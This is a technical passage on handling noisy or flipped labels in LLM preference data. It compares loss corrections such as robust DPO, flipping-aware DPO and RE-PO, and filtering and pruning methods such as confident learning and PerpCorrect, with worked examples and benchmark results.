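Forward correction, which Patrini and colleagues described in 2017, passes the model's predictions through the matrix of error rates before comparing them with the labels. For example, annotators might mark "refuse" on 70% of the prompts that deserve refusal and 10% of those that don't. If the model gives a prompt a probability p of deserving refusal, annotators should then mark it "refuse" with probability 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.6p. If they marked 55% of such prompts "refuse", the loss is lowest when p is 75%.

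Backward correction, which Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013, leaves the predictions unchanged and reweights the losses with the inverse of the matrix. In this example, the corrected loss for a recorded "refuse" is 1.5 times the ordinary loss for "refuse" minus 0.5 times the ordinary loss for "comply". For a recorded "comply", it is 1.17 times the loss for "comply" minus 0.17 times the loss for "refuse". Annotators mark a truly harmful prompt "refuse" 70% of the time and "comply" 30% of the time. When the corrected losses are averaged in those proportions, the "comply" terms cancel and the ordinary loss for "refuse" remains. The expected loss therefore equals the clean loss whatever the model predicts, whereas forward correction guarantees only that the two losses have the same minimum.

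### Estimating the matrix

A developer can estimate the matrix from anchor points, which are examples whose true label is certain. If every careful reader would refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, the share of annotators who marked such requests "refuse" directly estimates the 0.7. A developer with no list of anchor points can train an ordinary model on the noisy labels and use the examples with the most extreme predictions as anchor points. A safer method is to have experts relabel a random sample, creating a small trusted set, and count how often their labels differ from the recorded ones. With 200 preference pairs and a true flip rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

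Anchor points are hard to find in preference data because people disagree even when no labels are wrong. Suppose no pair in a dataset has a split more lopsided than 80–20. It could be that everyone agrees about the clearest pairs and 20% of labels were flipped, or that no labels were flipped and a fifth of people hold the minority view. Both cases produce the same recorded frequencies, so we can't distinguish them however much of this kind of data we collect.

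The Bradley–Terry model can sometimes settle the question, because it requires margins to add up along a chain of comparisons. In the earlier example, where A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the corrected margins add up only if the correction uses the true flip rate of 20%. But real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and this calculation would attribute any misfit to label noise.

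If every pair can have its own flip rate, no method can recover the true preferences without further assumptions. When 60% of labels favor answer A, the true preference could be 90% with a flip rate of 37.5%, or 10% with a flip rate of 62.5%. Methods for content-dependent noise therefore have to restrict how the flip rate varies, for instance by making it depend on answer length.

### Robust DPO

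Chowdhury and colleagues, who include the Natarajan of the 2013 paper, applied backward correction to preference pairs and called the result robust DPO. Its loss is

[(1 − ε) × DPO loss on the recorded label − ε × DPO loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

At an error rate of ε = 0.2, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and its reverse a weight of −0.33. Since 80% of labels are right, the right label has an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the wrong label has an average weight of zero.

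Since the two losses differ by exactly the margin, the formula simplifies to the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the margin. Robust DPO therefore adds a bonus for the margin, whereas conservative DPO penalizes it. The bonus is a third of the margin at ε = 0.2 and twice the margin at ε = 0.4.

This bonus increases the training push on every pair by the same amount. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, it pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, so the correction works only on average. On a single pair, the robust loss falls without limit as the margin grows, because the ordinary loss levels off at zero while the bonus keeps growing. If a model is flexible enough to memorize individual pairs, robust DPO drives their margins toward infinity faster than ordinary DPO does.

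Chowdhury and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. For a log-linear model with d parameters and n comparisons, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most on the order of

√(d/n) / [γβ(1 − 2ε)]

where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can produce. Flipping 20% of the labels raises the bound by a factor of 1.67, and flipping 40% raises it by a factor of 5.

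Multiplying the robust loss by 1 − 2ε shows where this factor comes from and does not move the minimum. The random error in the gradient then has the same bound at every flip rate, but the curvature of the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, so the same random error moves the minimum farther. Keeping the bound on this shift constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which matches the information that random flips destroy when two responses are nearly tied. The correction removes the bias but does not recover any of that information.

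The bound requires a known flip rate, and for neural networks it includes a term that does not shrink to zero as the data grow. With 7 billion parameters (d) and 50,000 comparisons (n), √(d/n) is about 370. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the error scales with noise, but not for predicting how large the error will be in a language model.

### What the correction restores under random noise

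With unlimited data, robust DPO restores both large and small margins, which no single lower β can do. In principle, this would let a developer restore firm refusals to dangerous requests without making the model more cautious about borderline ones.

The correction is least reliable for large margins. If 20% of labels are flipped, a response preferred 95% of the time, a margin of about 3, is recorded as preferred 77% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error of that recorded share is about 4 points, and dividing by 0.6 to correct for the noise raises it to about 7. If the recorded share is one standard error too low, the corrected margin is about 2. If it is one standard error too high, the corrected preference exceeds 100% and no finite margin fits. Without the correction, the same range of error gives margins between 1.0 and 1.5, which are much too small but vary far less.

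An inaccurate ε causes a similar problem. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 20% when the true rate is 10%, margins are a third too large on pairs where preferences are nearly evenly split, as if β had been cut by a quarter. The loss also treats any true preference above 87.5% as effectively unanimous. The choice of ε therefore partly determines the strength of regularization.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews, training GPT-2 large to write positive ones. They used 10,000 pairs, flipped each label with 40% probability, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. All the DPO runs used a β of 0.1. At this flip rate, the small-margin formula suggests that ordinary DPO with a β of 0.02 would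 be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include that run.

They also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and safety data without flipping any labels. Since the true error rate was unknown, they tried robust DPO at four values of ε and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. GPT-2 large gave the same ranking, with improvements of 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%.

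These results don't show that correcting for noise caused the improvement. At ε = 0.1, robust DPO adds a bonus of 0.125 times the margin to the ordinary DPO objective, while conservative DPO adds a penalty of 0.1 times the margin. Performance improved as the losses favored large margins more. The ranking would be the same if the labels were clean and a β of 0.1 were too high. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from their error bound that β needs careful tuning, but they kept it fixed.

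### A separate flip rate for each pair

Correcting for an average error rate can do harm when errors cluster. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, annotators marked 60% of the alarming but harmless prompts "refuse" and only 40% of the subtly harmful ones, with an overall error rate of 21%. A uniform correction for 21% noise turns these figures into 67% and 33%. The two groups are still in the wrong order, and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 34. If the developer knows that 60% of the labels in both groups are wrong, the same formula gives the right answers, 0% and 100%.

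Flipping-aware DPO, introduced by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tries to learn such patterns from the data. It is a forward correction with this loss for each pair:

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, and ε_x is the estimated flip rate for that pair. A logistic regression calculates ε_x from the mean and absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and implicit DPO rewards. Training warms up with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model.

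Forward and backward corrections differ most on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. These are the weights on a pair's gradient at a flip rate of 20%:

| Model's probability for the recorded preference | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

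If the model is confident that a label is wrong, forward correction gives the pair almost no weight, while robust DPO gives it more weight than ordinary DPO does. When the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, forward correction reverses the gradient, so the model trains on the opposite label.

Xu and colleagues proved that the corrected loss has the same minimum as the clean loss if the flip rates are right, and that the regression converges to the right flip rates if the language model's preferences are right. Each result assumes the other's conclusion, so they do not guarantee that alternating updates will work when both estimates start out wrong. The starting point mattered in the experiments. With 20% of labels flipped in HH_Golden, a dataset in which chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart, accuracy was 77–85% without the warm-up and 96–99% with it.

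In the main tests, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to the content of each pair, trained a 1-billion-parameter model, and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly. They also had a language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. The results on UltraFeedback, given as accuracy and win rate in percent, were:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
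|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2 / 67.0 | 67.2 / 66.7 | 70.1 / 65.6 | 73.1 / 66.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
| 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |

Flipping-aware DPO was about as accurate at 40% flips as at 20%, while robust DPO did worse than guessing at 40%, as one might expect when a uniform correction is applied to clustered errors. Win rates differed less, with flipping-aware DPO ahead of conservative DPO by less than a percentage point at 20% flips and by about three points at 40%. Its lead was much larger with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 40% flips, where it won 68.5% of comparisons, against 56.1% for both ordinary and conservative DPO.

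However, the added noise was unusually easy to undo. Xu and colleagues calculated a flip probability for each pair and flipped every label whose probability exceeded 80%. These errors follow a fixed rule, so a method that discovers the rule can reverse them and recover nearly all the lost information, which no method could do with random flips. Xu and colleagues did make the task somewhat harder by giving the regression only the length features when they added flips.

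On the original labels, flipping-aware DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback but had almost the same win rate. On HH_Golden, it won 88.7% of comparisons, against 88.4% for conservative DPO and 87.0% for ordinary DPO. The listed training settings do not include β, and the paper reports no sweep over it. This omission matters more for the small gains on the original labels than for the results with added flips, because changing β cannot restore a reversed preference order.

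The design also excludes an important kind of bias, in which annotators favor certain kinds of answers. Each pair has one flip rate, which is the same whichever answer is truly better. The regression can learn that annotators often make mistakes on long answers, but not that they favor the longer answer or the one that refuses. Modeling such a preference would require two flip rates per pair, one for each answer that could be truly better.

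### Estimating reliability during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a flip rate for each annotator instead of each pair. They use expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to those estimates. The hidden quantity here is whether each label is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability w that a label is correct is

w = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

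If an annotator flips 10% of labels and the model gives a recorded label a probability of 5%, w is 32%. The model then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. RE-PO estimates each annotator's reliability as the average of w over all their labels and updates this estimate gradually during training.

When the underlying loss is DPO, RE-PO weights each pair's gradient by w − p, the same weight as in forward correction. RE-PO is therefore a forward correction that estimates its flip rates during training. In Cao and colleagues' main experiments, the data did not identify individual annotators, so RE-PO used a single flip rate for the whole dataset.

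AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to general instructions. On this benchmark, using RE-PO with DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral 7B from 28.5% to 35.5% and that of Llama 3 8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and 41.3%, and robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. With three other training losses, RE-PO's gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and loss.

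The seven-point gain on Mistral depended on RE-PO's settings. When Cao and colleagues changed the initial reliability or how quickly it was updated, the win rate fell to between 30.1% and 33.4%, still 1.6 to 4.9 points above ordinary DPO. They did not report the value of β or test other values for the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from better tuning.

Some of the labels that RE-PO rated as probably wrong do look wrong. In one pair, the prompt was to answer with only a number identifying a document's topic. The chosen answer gave the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems, some with wrong solutions. The rejected answer gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct.

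On MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO improved the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most annotators had an estimated reliability close to 1, but some scored much lower. A low score means only that someone's labels conflict with the model's learned preferences, so a careless annotator and a careful one with minority views could get the same score. RE-PO assumes one correct preference for each pair, so if parents disagree about secretly reading a child's messages, it treats the less common view as error. AlpacaEval does not test how this affects safety.

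Cao and colleagues proved that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In a test with artificially added noise, the estimated reliability closely followed the true one. This result is encouraging for random errors, but it doesn't address mistakes that the model shares with its annotators.

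### Leaving suspicious labels unmatched

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SelectiveRM, which excludes suspicious labels during training. It works with individual answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. A frozen language model first represents each prompt and answer as a vector. SelectiveRM then matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions so that the total penalty is as low as possible. A match has a higher penalty if the two answers differ in meaning or if the label disagrees with the prediction. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, SelectiveRM matches only the 80% of labels with the lowest penalties and leaves the rest out of that training step.

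This method removes labels that disagree with the predictions for similar answers. It would not help if annotators had mislabeled most answers of the same kind, because the wrong labels would agree with one another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the noise resembles a consistent pattern.

The method also needs an estimate of the noise rate, for which Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Yeh and colleagues' committee disputed roughly 25% of the pairs in the same dataset, and robust DPO worked best when its assumed flip rate was 10%. Using these figures as flip rates in robust DPO would multiply the margins on close calls by 4.5, 2 and 1.25 respectively. This wide range makes it hard to treat the error rate of a real preference dataset as known.

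Pan and colleagues present SelectiveRM as a method for content-dependent noise, but their experiments flipped labels at fixed rates. With 20% flips in PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 64% of the variation in the correct labels after ordinary training, 67% with forward correction and 77% with SelectiveRM. Forward correction reduced the average absolute error from 0.27 to 0.11 but barely changed the squared error. This would be expected if forward correction mostly stretched the predictions back toward 0 and 1, improving the right ones and worsening the wrong ones. SelectiveRM reduced both kinds of error, so it probably did more than restore the scale of the predictions.

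Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train two 7-billion-parameter language models. SelectiveRM improved both models' safety scores on all three benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5's score rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. A change in reward scale is unlikely to explain the gains, because GRPO, the training algorithm, normally divides rewards by their spread among the answers to each prompt. But they used only one KL penalty weight, 0.001, and did not measure helpfulness or over-refusal. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so the gains could come from the models refusing more often, which would be a move along the same frontier.

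## Removing or relabelling training pairs

Corrected losses leave the recorded labels unchanged. A developer can instead edit the data before training by deleting pairs that look mislabelled or reversing their labels.

### Removal and reversal compared

Suppose random flips have made 20% of the labels wrong. As calculated earlier, 100 such labels carry as much information on close calls as 36 correct ones. Removing 20 of the 100 at random would leave the equivalent of 29 correct labels.

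Real detectors make mistakes. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, tested a way of finding label errors on small photographs, a fifth of which had wrong labels. It found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged really were wrong. The last two rows of this table assume the same accuracy on preference pairs:

| What the developer does | Labels left | Share of them wrong | Information on close calls |
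|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20% | 36 |
| Removes a fifth at random | 80 | 20% | 29 |
| Removes every wrong label | 80 | 0% | 80 |
| Reverses every wrong label | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Removes the flagged labels | 74 | 4% | 64 |
| Reverses the flagged labels | 100 | 11% | 60 |

Reversing flagged labels is better than removing them if the detector is perfect, but with this detector removal is slightly better. Removing a correct label by mistake only loses its information, while reversing it also adds evidence for the wrong answer. For the same number of flags, reversal is better only if more than about 72% of them are correct. Both figures are probably optimistic for close calls, where a detector has the least evidence.

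### Finding suspect pairs

The simplest way to detect mislabelled pairs is to score them with a reward model trained on the same data. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a 2025 study of preference datasets, describes a filter that drops every pair whose rejected answer scores at least as high as the chosen one. But if the model was trained on a mislabelled pair, it may have memorized the wrong label. It would then score the chosen answer higher, and the filter would keep the pair.

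Northcutt and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. They split the data into four parts and get predictions for each part from a model trained on the other three. For each class, they average the probability that the models assign to it on examples with that label. They flag an example if the probability of a different class reaches that class's average. Using these averages as thresholds adjusts for a model's overconfidence about a particular class. Cleanlab, the tool that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, uses this method.

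For preference pairs, one can put the two answers in random order and treat "the first is better" and "the second is better" as the classes. Because the order is random, both classes have about the same threshold. If that threshold is 70%, the method flags a label whenever the held-out model gives the opposite preference a probability of at least 70%.

The proof that this procedure finds all the wrong labels and no others assumes that every example has one true class and that errors depend only on that class. Honest disagreement between annotators violates the first assumption. If annotators split 75–25 on a prompt, an accurate held-out model gives the majority preference a probability of 75%, so a threshold of 70% flags every minority vote as an error.

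Another detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged over its tokens. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the log perplexity of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Preference training should make good answers more probable, so a high value suggests that the label is reversed.

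Before any preference training, the differences for correct and flipped pairs formed a single hump around zero, so they could not be used to separate the two groups. In a method called PerpCorrect, Kong and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on about 50 pairs known to be correct, which split the hump into two overlapping ones. They fitted a bell curve to each, selected the pairs with the most extreme differences, reversed the labels of the likely flips, and continued training on those pairs. Repeating this for several rounds moved the humps further apart. Finally, they reversed the label of every pair on the wrong side of the point where the two curves cross.

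They tested it with Llama 2 7B on HH_Golden, the dataset of easily distinguished answers. The table gives reward accuracy on test pairs:

| Labels flipped at random | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.5% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Robust DPO | 96.7% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 94.9% |

Robust DPO, which doesn't try to find individual errors, achieved most of the same improvement. Finding the errors mattered more on OASST1, a harder dataset of assistant conversations. With the model phi-2, robust DPO did worse there than ordinary DPO at every noise level. PerpCorrect scored between 68% and 71%, while ordinary DPO fell from 67% to 52% as the noise increased.

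### Easy pairs, hard pairs and wrong labels

A negative margin can mean that the label is wrong, or that the model has not learned why it is right. Suppose an annotator prefers a clumsy but valid proof to an elegant one with a hidden mistake. A small model that can't find the mistake will favor the elegant proof, so the correct label will have a negative margin, just as a wrong one would. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar case in Amazon reviews, using a simple classifier that ignores word order. One customer gave one star with the comment "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." Their method flagged the rating as an error and suggested five stars.

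Research on image classification dealt with easy and hard examples first, mostly to save computing costs. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analyzed a linear classifier that learns from labels produced by another linear classifier, the teacher. They found that keeping the hard examples, which lie near the teacher's boundary, works better when data are plentiful, because the easy ones are then redundant. When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, which convey the general pattern. With an ideal measure of difficulty, the error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, much faster than with random selection.

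An imperfect measure limits how much data can usefully be pruned. If the boundary used to score examples was 10 degrees from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brought no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%. In practice, Sorscher and colleagues could discard 20% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by such scores is generally unsuitable when 30% of the data or less will remain.

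The teacher in this theory labels every example correctly, including the hardest. In noisy preference data, hard pairs and mislabelled pairs both have low margins. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and 400 of those are among the 1,000 pairs with the lowest margins. If a developer keeps only those 1,000 pairs as the hardest examples, the error rate rises from 5% to 40%.

Recent papers on preference data make opposite recommendations. Gao, Li and colleagues recommend discarding the hard pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). To identify these, they repeatedly split the data in half, trained with DPO on one half and measured the loss on the other. Training on only the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest held-out loss raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B.

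They argue that most of the discarded pairs are too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled. On Argilla-7K, a small dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance that those pairs caused. On UltraFeedback, reversing the labels that an outside reward model disputed raised Mistral's win rate only to 15.4%. Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs, and the best share of Argilla-7K to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

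The reversal test on Argilla-7K could miss a large minority of wrong labels, because reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal would make 70% wrong. The test also used a dataset with a reputation for high quality, and hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors. The result about model size is more persuasive, because a wrong label does not become right when a larger model trains on it.

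Regularization could also explain part of the gain. The discarded pairs are those whose labels conflict most with what the model learned from the other data, so training on them keeps its margins smaller. Training without them produced larger margins on test pairs and more confident answers, as a lower β also tends to do. Gao, Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate, but they fixed β at 0.01 when they compared easy and hard pairs. They also note that their method tends to favor longer answers.

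The opposite rule comes from Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed margins with a Llama model that had already gone through preference training, and kept the tenth of the pairs with the lowest margins. Negative margins count as lowest, so the pairs this model considers mislabelled are the first to be kept. These are the length-adjusted win rates after DPO:

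| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Lowest-margin tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Training on the selected tenth of the data matched or beat training on all of it, but a random tenth also beat the full data or came within about 1.3 points of it. Selection added about one point over random choice, so most of the apparent efficiency comes from redundancy in the data.

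In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much a training step on it would reduce validation loss. Further training worked best on the middle third of pairs, ranked by influence. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at telling good answers from bad, and training on the highest third increased the margins of a few pairs at the expense of many others.

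A pair that helped one model could harm another. Whether a label is correct does not depend on the model trained on it, so influence must measure something besides correctness. An approximation of the influence score that takes less compute improved win rates by an average of 13.58% while using 50–64% of the data. It is a promising way to choose training data, but the improvement is not evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

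### Other effects of pruning

Pruning can change the balance between kinds of prompts. If a filter removes 30% of safety pairs and 10% of helpfulness pairs, the ratio of safety pairs to helpfulness pairs falls by 22%, even if every removal was justified. Sorscher and colleagues found that all the pruning measures they tried on ImageNet made the classes less balanced and hurt accuracy, so they had to rebalance the classes.

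Training a reward model on a selected subset of the data can raise its accuracy on some kinds of comparison and lower it on others. When Qi and colleagues used the selected tenth of the Skywork data instead of all of it, accuracy fell from 84% to 61% on reasoning comparisons but rose from 80% to 84% on safety comparisons. A random tenth gave 63% on reasoning and 78% on safety, so the loss in reasoning came mainly from having less data, while the improvement in safety came from the selection.

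Some filters remove pairs with similar scores, whether or not their labels are wrong. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, keep the pairs with the largest score difference between the two answers. Training on a single label treats the preference as unanimous, and they show that this distorts the training loss least when the preference is clear. Collecting enough labels to avoid the distortion would be expensive, because estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels per pair.

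To test the measure, GPT-4 compared the answers in 512 HH-RLHF pairs, 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest. But the measure uses the absolute difference, so it ignores which answer the annotator chose. The filter removes pairs where the preference is uncertain, but it can keep the most obvious labelling errors, because the difference is also large when the reward model strongly prefers the rejected answer.

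Removing close calls also affects regularization, because training on them leads a reward model to give similar answers similar scores. Without them, it may learn larger margins. Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved "calibrated accuracy", but they calculate this from the logistic function of the margin, so it can rise simply because a model has become more confident.

Like hard pairs, minority views are at risk because a model trained mostly on the majority's labels predicts them poorly. Sorscher and colleagues did a preliminary check of whether pruning hurts some ImageNet classes more than others, and found no substantial differences. That is only mildly reassuring for preference data, because a minority view can appear in many kinds of prompts without forming a class that anyone could rebalance.

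Yang and colleagues, who study deliberate label flips, bound the bias that pruning can introduce. Their defense removes the K pairs whose reversal could affect training most, without trying to work out which labels are wrong. They split the resulting gradient error into the effect of any remaining flips and the bias that removal would cause even if every label were correct. With N pairs in total, this bias is at most 4βK/N, so the guarantee weakens as the developer removes more pairs.

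### Evidence from inside and outside the dataset

A filter that uses only the dataset cannot add information to it. Training a model, removing the pairs whose labels contradict its predictions and retraining is another way of learning from the original labels, with different weights on them. On close calls with 20% of labels flipped at random, 100 labels therefore still carry no more information than 36 correct ones after such filtering. Removing exactly the wrong labels would raise this to 80, and correcting them would raise it to 100, but both require information from outside the dataset about which labels are wrong.

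A dataset can, however, provide evidence of its own errors, because labels on similar pairs can be compared. The earlier example of 1,000 prompts shows when this works. In that example, 210 labels were wrong, either spread evenly or concentrated on difficult prompts, and the model learned only the share of "refuse" labels for each kind of prompt.

When the errors are evenly spread, confident learning flags all 210 wrong labels and no correct ones. The model gives the correct label a probability of 79% on every prompt, which is above the average probability for both "refuse" (57%) and "comply" (73%).

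When the errors fall on the difficult prompts, the thresholds rise to 75% and 87%. The model gives the wrong label a probability of only 60% on the alarming and subtly harmful prompts, so confident learning flags nothing. A simpler filter that flags every label the model disagrees with does worse, because it flags 140 correct labels and no wrong ones. So filtering can repair the errors that only shrank the margins, but not those that moved the frontier.

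Filters that remove suspected label errors can do much better than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, confident learning raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% when 20% of labels were wrong, and from 60.2% to 86.7% when 40% were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues used no outside labels and trained their networks from scratch. The networks made 350 passes over the data, long enough to memorize many wrong labels, and filtering prevented some of this memorization.

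Stopping training early would probably not have closed the whole accuracy gap between training with and without filtering. On a million Amazon reviews, accuracy without filtering fell from 86.3% after 20 passes to 84.4% after 50, while accuracy with filtering rose from 89.8% to about 90.2%. However, this test favored the method because Northcutt and colleagues had raised the error rate by including many reviews that their own filters had flagged.

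The gains were smaller on ordinary data. Removing flagged images from ImageNet beat removing random ones in nearly all comparisons, but improved accuracy only moderately. People checked 500 of the flagged images and found a real problem with 58% of them, counting images with several objects and overlapping categories as well as errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds on CIFAR-10 do not match the ones people recognize. Preference training often makes only one pass over the data, so there is less memorization for a filter to prevent.

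With language models, it is harder to separate inside information from outside information, because a detector built from a pretrained model also uses knowledge from pretraining. If the developer then trains the same model, it already had that knowledge without the filter. Using a stronger model as the detector does add new information.

Cleaning sometimes needs only a little outside information. With 40% of labels flipped, PerpCorrect's accuracy on HH_Golden was 81% with 10 trusted pairs, 94% with 30 and 96% with 200. The trusted pairs show which kind of answer should win, and the other 12,000 pairs supply the detail. This works well for random flips but is less certain to work for errors concentrated on an unusual kind of prompt. If that kind makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 50 pairs will miss it about 60% of the time.

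The choice of trusted examples also determines which errors a method finds. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for training labels that increase a reward model's loss on a small trusted set. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and changed 6.6% of the labels to favor the longer answer. Their trusted set consisted of pairs in which the preferred answer was short and helpful. The method detected the altered labels with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for scores based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the trusted examples. When the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

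They then applied the method to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random sample of 100. The method does find errors, but by these judgments, reversing all 100 suspect labels would correct 47 and introduce 38 new errors, so removing the pairs or having people review them again would be safer.

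Using outside evidence, such as a trusted set or a judge, to correct labels adds that source's preferences to the data. A trusted set of short answers exposes labels that favor longer answers, and a trusted set of refusals would flag labels that favor compliance, even where those labels are correct. In the example of 1,000 prompts, a careful judge would reverse the 120 wrong "refuse" labels on prompts that only sound alarming, but a judge that reacts to the same alarming words as the annotators would instead reverse the 80 correct "comply" labels.

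## Experiments that add noise to clean preferences

Real preference datasets don't mark which labels are wrong, so to measure the harm from errors, researchers often start with labels they can treat as correct and make a known share of them wrong. These labels usually come from a large reward model, whose scores then serve as the gold reward.

Adding noise to clean preferences can test whether noise only acts like stronger regularization. If it does, the best β should be lower for noisy labels than for clean ones, and a model trained on noisy labels at that lower β should match one trained on clean labels. If models also learn the errors, they may need a higher β, and may still perform worse than models trained on clean labels even at the best setting.

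### Three kinds of noise on a small model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a T5 language model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful answers in dialogues. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct labels for pairs of the small model's own answers. The researchers then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong in one of three ways:

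- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- "Stochastic" noise draws each label from a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature γ, so answer A wins with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/γ) and most errors fall on close calls.
- "Gaussian" noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two.

They trained with DPO at a β of 0.5 and measured the win rate, which is how often the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time.

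Shrinking margins alone would produce a curve of this shape. Suppose the gold scores of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve, and training on clean labels raises the average by four standard deviations. If random flips shrink that gain in proportion to 1 − 2ε, the win rate is nearly 100% with no flips, 96% at a flip rate of 20%, 87% at 30%, 71% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The curve starts out flat because a model that wins almost every comparison still wins nearly as many after losing much of its reward. The steep part therefore doesn't prove that noise has destroyed information, though it may have.

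The result at 50% noise fits the regularization view less well. At that level, the labels are completely random and contain no preference. If the noise acted only as regularization, it would be infinitely strong and leave the starting model unchanged, with a win rate of 50%. Instead, training on the random labels made the model worse, and its win rate fell below 50%.

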